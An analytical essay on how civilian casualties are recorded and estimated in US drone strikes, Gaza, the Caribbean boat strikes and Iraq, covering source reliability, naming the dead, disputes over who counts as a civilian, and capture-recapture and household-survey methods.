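Journalists rarely reached the sites, so a small number of people supplied most of the information. In Columbia's recount, anonymous officials were the only source for 100 to 219 of the militants, and the reports gave no detail about 36 to 71 of those beyond the label "militant". *Living Under Drones* (2012), by law clinics at Stanford and NYU, found that 74 percent of the articles New America used for the first seven months of 2012 took their militant counts only from anonymous officials, nearly all of them Pakistani.

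Critics of the Pakistani army argue that it had political reasons to describe as many of the dead as possible as militants. Requiring two articles does not solve this, since both may quote the same official. It can also make the problem worse by excluding a villager's account that only one newspaper reports. An earlier criticism, published on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, was that New America classed people as militants by default when their status was unknown or contested. Adding the "unknown" category in 2012 partly addressed this.

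Officials' counts could be biased in either direction. Pakistan's Foreign Ministry publicly condemned civilian deaths, and in March 2013 a UN investigator said that the government had told him of at least 400. According to the blog emptywheel, which quotes the BBC, Pakistan later put civilian deaths since 2008 at 67 and did not explain the change. The two figures may start from different dates, but New America counts only about 100 civilian deaths before 2008, too few to explain the drop. A recorder should therefore treat an official number as one more claim, and note who made it and when.

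Singh notes that al-Qaeda and the Taliban have exploited inflated civilian tolls and denied the deaths of their commanders. After a strike in February 2012, a Taliban commander said that the targeted man's wife and child had died with him, and the Bureau recorded 0 to 2 civilian deaths. Bergen criticised the Bureau for using this source. He was right that the source was poor, but the 0-X formula kept the claim out of the minimum. His own claim that no civilians had died in Pakistan that year was much stronger than his evidence.

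Fighters can also distort the count by removing their dead. After a strike in April 2011, a shopkeeper told the Associated Press that 20 militants, three children and two women had died. Villagers held a funeral for the women and children, but somebody took the militants' bodies away. A reporter who counted graves would have found only the civilians.

Repetition makes weak information look stronger. News organisations quote the trackers, whose figures come from news organisations, and the Bureau also checked its entries against the other two databases. Singh suggests using the overlap between the ranges as common ground. From 2004 to July 2013, New America's highest estimate of the civilian share of deaths was 15 percent and the Bureau's lowest was 12 percent. This overlap is not independent confirmation, because if officials misled the reporters, both databases would be wrong in the same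 direction.

Fieldwork partly avoids this problem. The Stanford and NYU researchers interviewed more than 130 people, including 69 witnesses, survivors and relatives of victims, and judged the Bureau's data the most reliable then available. The interviews took place outside the tribal areas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drone strikes in Pakistan have killed many civilians, study says* (2012), and a Pakistani group, the Foundation for Fundamental Rights, helped find the interviewees. That group was a partner of Reprieve, a British legal charity that brought cases over drone strikes and had approached the researchers about doing the study. Interviews with witnesses chosen this way can help reconstruct particular strikes, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all the dead were civilians.

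The Associated Press took statements from about 80 witnesses and found civilian deaths that earlier press reports had missed. It also found that two linked strikes on 1 January 2011 had killed 14 Taliban and no civilians. Since its fieldwork supported official accounts in some cases and contradicted them in others, the trackers had good reason to use it.

### What names add

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism later tried to identify each of the dead. According to its *Naming the Dead*, its journalists had named more than 550 of the at least 2,500 people killed at the time of writing. They published the sources for each name, including the original sources that news reports had relied on.

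Publishing the names of the dead lets other people check reported deaths. One of the men who died at Datta Khel was Haji Babat, a tribal policeman. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Haji Babat* page cites a sworn statement by his son, who said that his father had worked for the government for seven or eight years, which a pay record or a former colleague could confirm. Names also make it harder to inflate a toll, because somebody has to invent a person with a village and relatives, and they help researchers see when several articles describe the same death. Armed groups sometimes help by publishing tributes to members who have died.

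Lists of the named dead contain errors. Ustad Ahmad Farooq was listed among the militants killed in a June 2011 strike, but he later released a video eulogy for a dead comrade. The Bureau's translators could not tell whether "Mohammed Sheen" was a full name or whether "Sheen" was just the Urdu letter "sh", perhaps misheard on a bad telephone line. Lists for Datta Khel include both a Dindar Khan and a Nendar Khan, who may be the same man. The database also accepted names that only one source had reported. A long list of names is therefore a good check on a minimum death toll, but a name alone doesn't establish that somebody was a civilian.

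### Recording practice now

Every Casualty, a British organisation, published its Standards for Casualty Recording in 2016, and the UN human rights office issued guidance for casualty recorders in 2019. Under both, recorders should explain their definitions and methods, treat victims on all sides alike, correct their records as evidence arrives and protect the people who supply it. The UN office generally uses "reasonable grounds to believe" as its standard of proof when it records casualties itself.

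Airwars, founded by the Bureau's former drone investigator Chris Woods, grades each incident. "Confirmed" means that the force responsible has accepted that it harmed civilians. "Fair" requires at least two credible sources and signs that the force was operating nearby. "Weak" means there is a single source, "contested" means sources blame more than one force, and "discounted" means later evidence has undermined the report. These grades let readers limit a count to the better-supported incidents. But because "confirmed" depends on an admission by the attacker, a well-documented strike may never be graded above "fair".

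A recorder should open an entry for each strike, save every report in the local language as well as in English, and trace each claim back to the person who first made it. Five articles that quote the same official are one source. The recorder should enter the number of dead and their status in separate fields, each with a minimum, a maximum and a reason for any figure left out. The recorder should also keep every spelling of a name until someone has ruled out duplicates, and withhold names from publication if releasing them would endanger relatives.

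Recorders also need to recheck entries weeks and months later, when injured people may have died or families may have spoken. Where AI may have helped choose the target, every official statement about how the force found it is worth saving, because these accounts can change, as CENTCOM's did in the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Recorders should also keep a dated copy of each version of the database. The Bureau's minimum for civilian deaths in 2011 fell from 75 in July 2012 to 52 a year later, so anyone quoting it needs to say which version they used.

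## Deciding which of the dead were civilians

On 1 July 2016 the United States published its first official totals for the drone war in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*. The summary covers 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015, mostly in Pakistan and Yemen, and reports that they killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had recorded 380 to 801 civilian deaths for the same years, according to Airwars' *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016).

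The two sides disagreed much more about who the dead were than about how many people had died. The Bureau's minimum for all deaths was 2,753, which is 13 percent higher than the government's 2,436, but its minimum for civilian deaths was six times the government's. On these minimums, civilians made up 2.6 percent of the dead by the government's count and 14 percent by the Bureau's.

The totals alone don't quite prove this. At the minimums, the Bureau had 317 more total deaths and 316 more civilian deaths, so the government might have missed or left out about 317 people, nearly all of them civilians. If the government's upper figures are used instead, the gap in total deaths shrinks to 56 but the gap in civilian deaths is still 264, so about 200 people would have to be in both counts under different labels. The two sides also may not have counted the same strikes. Zenko (2016), in *Questioning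 Obama's Drone Deaths Data*, put the number of strikes under Obama at about 528, although that count ran six months longer.

Individual strikes give clearer evidence of disputes over how to label the dead. In October 2011 a missile strike on a car in North Waziristan killed Tariq Khan, who was 16, and his cousin Wahid, who was 12 by some accounts. Days earlier Tariq had travelled to Islamabad for a meeting and rally against drone strikes. An anonymous US official acknowledged the strike and the deaths but said that the dead were militants, not children.

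### What each side said about the gap

The government's main explanation was that it had more information. Its analysts had video, informants and intercepted communications from before and after a strike, so they could learn that a man whom neighbours called a civilian had been giving or following orders in an armed group. Officials also blamed false stories that terrorist groups had planted in the local press. They said they had counted a dead person as a non-combatant unless they had enough evidence that the person was a combatant.

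Some of this is plausible, since a family may not know what a son did for an armed group, or may not want to say. But the rule for unclear cases is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 116. The Bureau had named only 732 of the people killed in Pakistan since 2004, and at least 1,765 were still unnamed. In "signature strikes", the CIA attacked people because of their pattern of behaviour, without knowing who they were. Its leaked records list some of the dead only as "other militants" or "foreign fighters". Either officials had secret intelligence that justified nearly every label, or they accepted weak evidence.

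Critics wanted a list that would let outsiders find out which of the dead were civilians. Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union asked for the date and place of every strike, with the number and status of the dead. The government gave only one total for seven years and four countries, and said it was not addressing specific incidents.

Fieldwork shows why a list would have mattered. Associated Press reporters found 56 civilian deaths in ten Pakistani strikes, and a later investigation found 41 more in one strike on a camp in Yemen in December 2009. If the official total includes all eleven strikes and the investigators were right, at most 19 civilians died in the other 462 strikes. The Bureau had also named 213 civilians killed in Pakistan under Obama, almost twice the official maximum for all the countries combined. Some of those people may have been fighters, but the government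 chose not to challenge individual names.

One popular criticism was weaker because it compared official figures with different scopes. Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer at Reprieve, noted that officials had admitted in 2011 to "only 60" civilian deaths and asked whether anyone could believe that only four more had followed. The earlier figure covered Pakistan from 2008, before Obama took office, whereas the later one started in 2009 and also covered other countries. She also used only the bottom of the later range, 64.

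### Men of military age

In May 2012 the New York Times reported that the administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Reprieve's *Opaque Transparency* (2016), a highly critical account of the drone programme, quotes an official's complaint to the newspaper: "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

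In a footnote to the 2016 release, the government answered that such men may be non-combatants and that it did not count all of those near a target as combatants. This denied an automatic rule, but the Times had described a presumption that evidence could overturn. The footnote is also in the present tense, and the government said elsewhere in the release that its review methods had "evolved over time", so the denial doesn't settle how analysts labelled the dead in 2010 or 2011.

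People who died beside a fighter are hard to classify. In August 2012 Salem Ahmed bin Ali Jaber, a Yemeni cleric, preached against al-Qaeda. Two days later three fighters came to his village and asked for him, and he went out to meet them with his cousin, a policeman. American missiles killed all five men as they argued. Unnamed Yemeni officials said all of the dead were al-Qaeda fighters. Anyone who treats closeness to a target as evidence of membership will record five combatants, but by the village's account three of the dead were fighters and two were civilians. The family later said a Yemeni security official had offered them $100,000 and told them the strike was a mistake.

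The footnote also narrows the meaning of "non-combatant". Like the law of war, it excludes members of a warring party and people taking a direct part in hostilities, but it also excludes anyone "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense". The government did not say who was in this extra category or how many of the dead it had placed there. A checker using the ordinary definition of a civilian might therefore disagree with the official label even after seeing the same intelligence.

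### Brennan's claim of zero

John Brennan, then Obama's chief counterterrorism adviser and later head of the CIA, made the most testable official claim about the campaign in Pakistan. On 29 June 2011 he said, "For nearly a year, there hasn't been a single collateral death". One well-documented civilian death in that period would be enough to disprove it.

Within weeks the Bureau had examined 116 strikes from the period. It identified at least 45 civilian deaths in ten of them, including six children it named, and thought 15 other strikes might have killed 66 or more civilians. The period also included the Datta Khel strike, so a count of zero civilian deaths can be correct only if every man killed there was a legitimate target.

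In August Brennan told the New York Times that the government had "not found credible evidence of collateral deaths". This is a weaker claim, because it depends on which evidence officials find credible. In 2013 the news agency McClatchy obtained CIA records that listed one civilian death from a strike on 22 April 2011, two months before his speech. The Bureau's cases were already strong, but officials could dismiss them as hostile propaganda, which they could not do with the CIA's own records.

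Other official numbers were inconsistent with each other. In Reprieve's list of anonymous briefings, officials said in April 2010 that about 20 civilians had died since Obama took office. In May 2012 an official put the total since he took office in single digits. The total could have fallen only if somebody had removed or relabeled earlier deaths, or if the officials were counting different things. The Times article that gave the single-digit figure also reported the rule about military-age men, and that rule may explain the drop.

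### Operation Haymaker

In 2015 a source in the intelligence community gave The Intercept, an American news site, secret documents that became known as the Drone Papers. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* uses them to examine Operation Haymaker, a campaign against specific people in north-eastern Afghanistan in 2012 and early 2013.

During five months of the campaign, 27 airstrikes killed 155 people. The military recorded all 155 as "enemy killed in action", or EKIA, but only 19 people were "jackpots", the people the strikes were meant to kill. The documents don't make clear whether the 155 include those 19, so either 88 or 89 percent of the dead were not the intended targets. The military's table gives a success rate of 70 percent, which is 19 jackpots divided by 27 missions and doesn't count the other people who died.

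The source said that analysts labelled a dead person EKIA unless evidence showed that he was not a military-age male or not an unlawful combatant. One strike record supports part of this account. In November 2012 a drone killed a man whom the task force believed to be Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. The record lists one EKIA but describes confirmation that he was Munib as "pending", so the military had labelled the man an enemy before it was sure who he was. Days later NATO announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib in an operation on a different date, so the drone may have killed someone else.

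The Haymaker figures don't show that nine in ten of the dead were civilians. A fighter travelling with a commander is a lawful target even if nobody knows his name, and the documents contain little about who the other people were. The 2016 totals also excluded Afghanistan, and the military's procedures differed from the CIA's. The leak is good evidence that "enemy killed" could mean "not shown to be a civilian" in at least one American campaign. The only evidence that this was common practice is the word of one anonymous source.

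### Subtracting known fighters from Gaza's dead

Leaked Israeli figures made it possible to estimate the civilian share of deaths across the whole war in Gaza. Gaza's Health Ministry publishes a death toll that doesn't separate civilians from fighters. In August 2025, *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, revealed figures from an Israeli military intelligence database. The database names 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. As of May 2025, it listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, a total of 8,900.

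The ministry's toll was then about 53,000. Subtracting 8,900 leaves 44,100 people, or 83 percent of the dead. Subtracting only the certain deaths leaves 45,670, or 86 percent. Both calculations assume that the ministry counted every fighter the army listed as dead, and that everyone else who died was a civilian.

That second assumption is the weaker one. The journalists' sources said the database leaves out fighters the army could not name and people who fought without belonging to either group. It also leaves out Hamas politicians, whom Israel treats as targets although +972 says the law protects them. Every unlisted fighter among the 53,000 dead lowers the civilian share, so the "at least" in the headline is too strong. But the ministry probably missed many deaths, and if most of those people were civilians, the true share could be higher.

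The table shows how much the result depends on the number of fighters, with the death toll held at 53,000.

| Fighters among the dead | Where the number comes from | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Database, certain deaths | 86% |
| 8,900 | Database, certain and probable deaths | 83% |
| 20,000 | Israel's outgoing chief of staff, January 2025 | 62% |
| 23,000 | Military sources cited by an Israeli think tank, June 2025 | 57% |
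| 26,500 | Number needed for one civilian per fighter | 50% |

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed in 2024 that the ratio was close to one civilian for each fighter. For that ratio to hold in May 2025, the number of dead fighters would have had to be almost three times what the database listed. The highest claim in the table is also lower than that number.

There are good reasons to trust the database more than the public claims. According to the sources, the army had specific intelligence for each death it listed as certain, while the larger totals came mostly from commanders' estimates. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said, "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." A battalion in Rafah killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, though an officer said all except two had been unarmed. Being unarmed doesn't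 make someone a civilian, but it isn't evidence that he was a fighter either.

The journalists obtained only the numbers, without the names or the intelligence behind them, so they could not check any individual entry. The army confirmed that the database exists, and its first reply did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army called the figures "incorrect" and inconsistent with its systems, without explaining the change. It could have rebutted them better by publishing its own figure for May 2025, split into certain and probable deaths.

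Another estimate is higher still, at about 94 percent. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports data from ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence, on the offensive that began in March 2025. This doesn't confirm the 83 percent, because it covers only a later part of the war.

### Removing deaths by definition

Since 2 September 2025, the US military has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it says carry drugs. *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause* (2026), an article in the Drug War Chronicle, cites a tally by the Washington Office on Latin America of 249 people dead or presumed dead by 30 November 2026, 123 of them by the end of 2025. The Associated Press counted at least 246 deaths in 73 disclosed strikes, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking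 boat* (2026).

None of the 123 dead is in the Pentagon's count of civilian deaths. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) mentions "targeted strikes" on "narco-terrorists" and says that Southern Command, which runs the campaign, found no incident in 2025 that more likely than not caused civilian casualties. The department defines a civilian casualty as the death or injury of "civilians who are protected as such". The report refers readers to the department's law of war manual for the different classes of people, but doesn't say which class the dead belonged to or why.

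Critics classify the same deaths the opposite way. Turse (2025), in *The U.S. Has Now Killed More Than 200 People in Ongoing Spree*, keeps a running tally for The Intercept that counts all of the dead as civilians. Annie Shiel of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told Responsible Statecraft that the victims were "people simply accused of a crime, outside of armed conflict". The Pentagon's worldwide total for 2025 is 153 civilians killed, all in Yemen. Including the already known deaths on the boats would raise that total by 80 percent, to 276.

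The critics have the better argument. Carrying drugs doesn't make someone a member of an armed group or a participant in hostilities, and the government has published little evidence that these people were either. After the strike of 30 November 2026, Southern Command cited "confirmed intelligence" but gave no names or nationalities. Even under the government's theory, the count of zero civilian deaths for 2025 is doubtful. According to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026), a senior Pentagon officer said in a classified briefing that some of the people killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking.

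There is also a prior dispute over which body of law governs the strikes. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) describes them as extrajudicial executions and applies the rules for law enforcement. Under those rules it would not matter whether a suspect was a "combatant", because police may not kill someone merely for smuggling. A casualty recorder can't settle that dispute, but can list the 123 deaths separately, with the label each side uses, so that the total still includes them.

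### Keeping the unknowns in their own column

The best protection against hidden assumptions is to publish separate counts of known civilians, known fighters and people of unknown status. New America's database counts the unknowns separately. By mid-2016 it listed 373 to 448 civilian deaths in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Counting the unknowns as civilians too would have raised the maximum to 797.

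The civilian share then depends on what fraction of the unknowns were civilians:

civilian share = (known civilians + fraction × unknowns) ÷ all deaths

Columbia's recount of the 2011 strikes in Pakistan found at least 456 deaths. Press reports strongly identified 56 of the dead as civilians and 105 as militants. If only strong identifications count, the status of the other 295 is unknown.

| Fraction of the 295 unknowns who were civilians | Civilian deaths | Civilian share |
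|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 12% |
| One quarter | 130 | 28% |
| Half | 204 | 45% |
| All | 351 | 77% |

The range is wide because the evidence about most of the dead was weak. Dropping the unknowns gives 56 out of 161, or 35 percent, which is accurate only if the unknowns divide in the same way as the people whom reporters identified. Recorders can narrow the range by accepting weaker evidence, as Columbia did to reach its minimum of 72 civilians (16 percent), provided they say so.

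If the 155 Haymaker deaths include the 19 intended targets, and all 19 were fighters, the same method counts the other 136 as unknown. The civilian share could then be anywhere from 0 to 88 percent, whereas the military's labels imply zero.

Before they start counting, recorders should decide what evidence each column requires. Age, sex and closeness to a target are worth recording, but none of them should be enough to classify someone as a known fighter. An armed group's funeral notice or a membership record would be much better evidence. Disputed groups, such as Hamas politicians or the people on the boats, need their own rows so that readers can move them between columns.

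If an AI system proposed the target, its recommendation should not count as evidence of the person's status either. Suppose a system such as Lavender flags a man as a fighter, a strike kills him, and the army records him as a fighter because of the flag. The system would then appear to be right every time, even if it had picked people at random. His status has to be determined from evidence the system did not produce, such as a document seized later or testimony from people who knew him.

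## Estimating the deaths that nobody recorded

The counts described so far are all based on recorded deaths. Casualty estimation uses either a sample of the population or the overlap between several lists to infer a total that includes unrecorded deaths. Recorded deaths are not a random sample, so researchers can't just scale them up by a fixed percentage. If reporters can reach the capital but not the villages, the villages will look safer than they are, no matter how many articles the reporters write.

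According to *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle, 2019), whether a death ends up on a list depends mainly on whether survivors trust the people compiling it and whether those people can reach them. Communities also know some victims better than others, so lists tend to miss children more often than adults, and people in remote areas more often than city dwellers.

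### Why small incidents go missing

Researchers had an unusual chance to test this bias in the Iraq war. Iraq Body Count, a British group, has listed civilian deaths since the 2003 invasion, mainly from media reports. Those reports centred on Baghdad and on highly visible bombings, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In October 2010 WikiLeaks released the Iraq War Logs, the US military's field reports from 2004 to 2009. Researchers could then check how many of the deaths soldiers had logged were already in Iraq Body Count's public database.

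*WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count* (Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts, 2013) found matches for 94.1 percent of the events that killed 20 or more people, but for only 17.4 percent of single killings. In its own comparison, Iraq Body Count matched 73.5 percent of the single deaths, and its totals imply a rate of about 93 percent for incidents with four or more deaths. Both teams had a stake in the result. Les Roberts had co-written a 2006 survey that reported a far higher death toll, and Iraq Body Count was assessing its own database.

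Even the smaller gap matters, because single killings made up 24,721 of the 66,081 deaths that the logs classed as civilian. At Iraq Body Count's rate, about 6,550 of those single deaths were new, more than half of the 12,438 new civilian deaths that the group's *Iraq War Logs* (2010) estimated. Press-based counts will therefore probably miss a larger share of the deaths from many small strikes on individuals than from a few large bombings with the same toll.

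### Estimating a total from two lists

Researchers use capture-recapture to estimate how many deaths are missing from every list. Biologists use the same method to count animals by catching, marking and releasing some, then checking how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. For war deaths, researchers use lists of names instead of catches.

Suppose a hospital's list, A, has 120 names and a list of obituaries, B, has 90. After comparing the names, researchers find that 54 people are on both. List B therefore includes 54 of the 120 people on list A, or 45 percent. If it also includes 45 percent of everyone who died, its 90 names are 45 percent of the total, and the total is 200:

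estimated total = (names on A × names on B) ÷ names on both = 120 × 90 ÷ 54 = 200

| | On list B | Not on list B |
|---|---|---|
| On list A | 54 | 66 |
| Not on list A | 36 | 44 (estimated) |

The lists together name 156 people, so an estimated 44 are missing from both. The formula gives no clue about who they were.

This only works if several assumptions hold. Both lists have to cover the same place and period. Being on one list must not change a person's chance of being on the other, and everyone must have the same chance of being on a given list. The researchers also have to match names correctly between the lists. In a war, at least one of these assumptions usually fails.

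### How the estimate goes wrong

If people on one list are more likely to be on the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. Suppose the compilers of list B copied 20 names from list A that they had not found themselves. List B grows to 110 names and the overlap to 74, so the formula gives 178 deaths instead of 200. The estimated number of deaths missing from both lists falls from 44 to 22, although nobody has found any more victims. In Syria, one documentation group told the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit organisation of statisticians, that it copied other groups' published records.

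The same error can occur without any copying. Suppose 100 people died in a city and 100 in villages, and each list includes 80 percent of the city's dead and 20 percent of the villages'. Each list then has 100 names. If the lists are independent within each area, they share 64 names from the city and 4 from the villages, and the formula gives 100 × 100 ÷ 68, or about 147 deaths instead of 200. Calculating the city and the villages separately gives the correct 100 for each. Statisticians call this stratification, and researchers in Peru divided the country into 59 areas to do it. The method requires knowing where each person died and having enough names in each area for a usable overlap.

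Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. In Guatemala, Catholic researchers and a coalition of mostly left-wing organisations both collected testimony about killings. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues explain that people who trusted one project were less likely to talk to the other.

Missed matches also raise the estimate. If different spellings hide 9 of the 54 matches in the example, the overlap falls to 45 and the estimate rises to 240. If a recorder wrongly treats two people as one, as could happen with Dindar Khan and Nendar Khan on the Datta Khel lists, the overlap increases and the estimate falls.

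The estimated death toll in Iraq depends heavily on how researchers match the war logs to other records. Carpenter and colleagues matched 46.3 percent of the logged deaths to Iraq Body Count's database, whereas Iraq Body Count matched 81.2 percent of the deaths logged as civilian. With the logs as list A and the database as list B, each rate is an estimate of the share of deaths that the database includes. The true toll would be about 2.2 times the database's count at the lower rate, but only 1.2 times at the higher one. If the matches were right, both multipliers would probably be too low, because soldiers and reporters were both more likely to record large incidents.

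It is hard to tell which matching was better, since researchers often had to compare the date, place and number of dead without names. HRDAG's *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count* corrects the group's own earlier results. The statisticians worry that Iraq Body Count may have listed some deaths twice and treated some separate deaths as one, but they still consider the database indispensable.

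### What a third list adds

With only two lists, researchers can't tell whether a large overlap means that the lists are nearly complete or that the compilers used the same sources. A third list helps because it may include some of the people missing from both of the others.

Suppose 200 people died and lists A and B each have 100 names. They share 80, because their compilers relied on the same hospital. The two-list formula gives only 125 deaths. A third list, C, comes from unrelated interviews and includes half of all the dead. Of the people on C, 40 are on neither A nor B, which is a sign that those two lists missed many more people than their overlap suggested. The formula for three lists is:

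people on no list = (A only × B only × C only × all three) ÷ (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

In this example, the formula gives (10 × 10 × 40 × 40) ÷ (40 × 10 × 10) = 40 unrecorded deaths. The three lists together name 160 people, so the estimated total is 200, which is correct.

The formula still assumes that the connection between A and B is equally strong among people on C and people not on C. Nobody can test this, because the second group includes the people on no list. Several statistical models may fit the recorded deaths equally well and still give different totals. Some victims, such as those in a village that no outsider visited, may also have had almost no chance of being on any list, and the calculation can miss them entirely.

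Courts and truth commissions have nevertheless used the method. In Guatemala, researchers found more than 54,000 different killings in three sources and estimated a total of more than 132,000. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues report that this and later analyses helped support the case that the army had committed genocide against the Maya. Analysts for the Yugoslavia tribunal used twelve data sources to estimate the number of dead in Bosnia.

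### Two estimates for Gaza

Gaza's Health Ministry records deaths by name, based on bodies reported by hospitals and morgues and deaths reported by relatives. Epstein explains in *Assessing the Gaza Death Toll* that the ministry at first added the relatives' reports without checking them, and that a judicial committee has reviewed them since October 2024. The ministry also relied heavily on a poorly explained "media reports" category until July 2024, then moved those deaths into other categories. Because reviews take time, the toll sometimes jumps on a single day when the ministry adds deaths from months before.

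In January 2025 Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues, of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, published a capture-recapture study in The Lancet. It used three lists: the ministry's hospital and morgue records, an online ministry survey in which relatives reported deaths, and obituaries on social media. Jamaluddine told the AFP news agency, in a story carried by The Journal, that her team included only deaths that relatives, morgues or hospitals had confirmed. According to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, the study extended a method Airwars had tried in 2024, which used names found online to check the ministry's list.

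Spagat, an economist at Royal Holloway, University of London, led a survey that did not use any of these lists. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports that interviewers visited 2,000 households in 200 places around New Year 2025. They asked one person in each household to list everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, and then to say what had happened to each of them. Fixing the list first makes it harder to count a death twice, which might happen if someone added a cousin whose own household also reported the death. Only 58 of the 2,058 eligible households refused.

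| | Capture-recapture study | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2025 | February 2026 |
| Data | Three lists of names | 2,000 households, 9,729 people |
| Cut-off date | 30 June 2024 | 5 January 2025 |
| Estimated violent deaths | 64,260 | 75,200 |
| 95 percent interval | 55,298–78,525 | 63,600–86,800 |
| Ministry's count | 37,877 | 49,090 |
| Ministry's count below estimate | 41 percent | 35 percent |

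The January 2025 estimate is 70 percent above the ministry's count, although the journal's press release, in Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, gives the difference as 41 percent.

The capture-recapture study's main weakness is that the ministry produced two of its three lists. If relatives didn't report deaths because a morgue had already recorded them, the overlap between lists would be too small and the estimate too high. If a strike killed everyone who might have reported a death or posted an obituary, the estimate would be too low. The estimate also depends on the choice of model. According to Spagat and colleagues, the intervals of the plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths. The bottom of that range is still 25 percent above the ministry's count.

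The survey's result is based on 393 violent deaths in the sample. Each person in the sample represented a little over 200 people in Gaza, so the raw estimate was 85,200. The sample had too many men and small households, so the researchers reweighted the answers, which lowered the estimate to 75,200. One interview team recorded 100 of the 393 deaths, partly because it worked in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. Without that team's data, the estimate falls to 64,100, but the lower end of its interval, 54,100, is still above the ministry's count.

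Other problems probably made the survey's estimate too low. Interviewers could not survey households in which everyone had died. They also could not reach the roughly one-fifth of the population still in northern Gaza, Gaza City and Rafah, so they interviewed people who had fled those areas. The researchers calculate that the estimate could rise by 7 to 27 percent if death rates were higher among those who stayed. The researchers also counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

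The two studies agree closely after allowing for their different cut-off dates. The ministry's count rose by 11,213 between those dates, and adding that to the earlier estimate of 64,260 gives 75,473, almost exactly the survey's estimate. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since both estimates have uncertainty intervals spanning about 23,000 deaths and the ministry probably missed deaths in those six months too. But the two methods have different weaknesses, so together they are strong evidence that the ministry's count was too low, and they contradict claims that the ministry had inflated it. Women, children and people over 64 made up 56 percent of violent deaths in the survey and a similar 54 percent in the ministry's records, though these figures don't settle how many of the dead were civilians.

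The survey also produced an estimate of 8,540 non-violent deaths beyond the number expected in peacetime. Earlier projections had put deaths from indirect causes at no less than four times the number of violent deaths. The survey ended before Gaza City's famine in August 2025, so the ratio of non-violent to violent deaths may have changed since.

### What Israeli officials have accepted

Israel had long dismissed the Gaza Health Ministry's figures because Hamas ran the ministry. In late January, Reuters (2026) relayed Israeli media reports, citing senior officers, that the military now accepted a toll of around 70,000. *Israeli military accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s toll of conflict deaths* (Arab News, 2026) reports an official as saying that the ratio of civilians to militants was still under review.

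A military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, then denied that the army had accepted the figures, according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026). The army said the officers' view did not reflect official data. But people senior enough to know had told several outlets that the army had accepted the figures. The army could settle the matter by publishing the data.

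Even Israel's reported acceptance covered only the ministry's recorded toll, not the higher estimates. Camino Gonzalez (2026) points out in *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll* that the recorded toll leaves out the missing and people who died of illness. It had reached 74,808 by 2 December 2026, according to WAFA's *Gaza death toll from Israeli genocidal war rises to 74,808* (2026). The survey's figure of 75,200 is similar but not comparable, because the survey stopped almost two years earlier. A checker also can't raise the latest toll by the survey's percentage, because the ministry has since added older deaths that it had missed.

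### The dispute over the Iraq surveys

Researchers running the Gaza survey could learn from the dispute over an earlier survey of Iraq. Gilbert Burnham and colleagues published that survey in The Lancet in October 2006, estimating that about 655,000 more people had died than would have without the invasion. A British minister told the House of Lords that the figure was significantly higher than other estimates and that no reliable estimates existed. *Counting the dead and making the dead count* points out that the minister did not mention the quality of the survey's data.

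Later surveys gave much lower figures. *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* (Spagat, 2024) recalculated the results with the same population figures and added combatants to Iraq Body Count's total. Spagat has criticised the 2006 survey for years, so he is not a neutral judge, but the paper includes his code. The table covers violent deaths from March 2003 to mid-2006.

| Source | Sample | Violent deaths | 95 percent interval |
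|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham survey | 1,849 households, 47 clusters | 670,000 | 440,000–940,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | 9,345 households, 971 clusters | 151,000 | 104,000–223,000 |
| University survey, 2013 | 1,976 households, 100 clusters | 110,000 | 67,000–160,000 |
| Iraq Body Count plus combatants | Mainly media reports | 77,000 | None |

Visiting clusters of neighbouring households saves travel, but neighbours often suffer the same attack, so a small number of clusters gives an unstable estimate. One of Burnham's 47 clusters reported 24 violent deaths in July 2006, after the period the survey was meant to cover. Those deaths added about 50,000 to the estimate, or roughly 2,000 each, compared with about 200 per reported death in Gaza.

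Chance in the choice of clusters can't easily explain the whole gap. Even an interval widened to allow for the Burnham survey's small and uneven sample starts at about 290,000 deaths. Critics argued that the interviewers began on main streets, where violence was probably worse. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham for refusing to disclose basic facts about the method, but it did not find that the estimate was wrong. Johns Hopkins University suspended him for collecting information that could identify the people interviewed. Spagat also cites allegations of fabricated data, which the university did not investigate.

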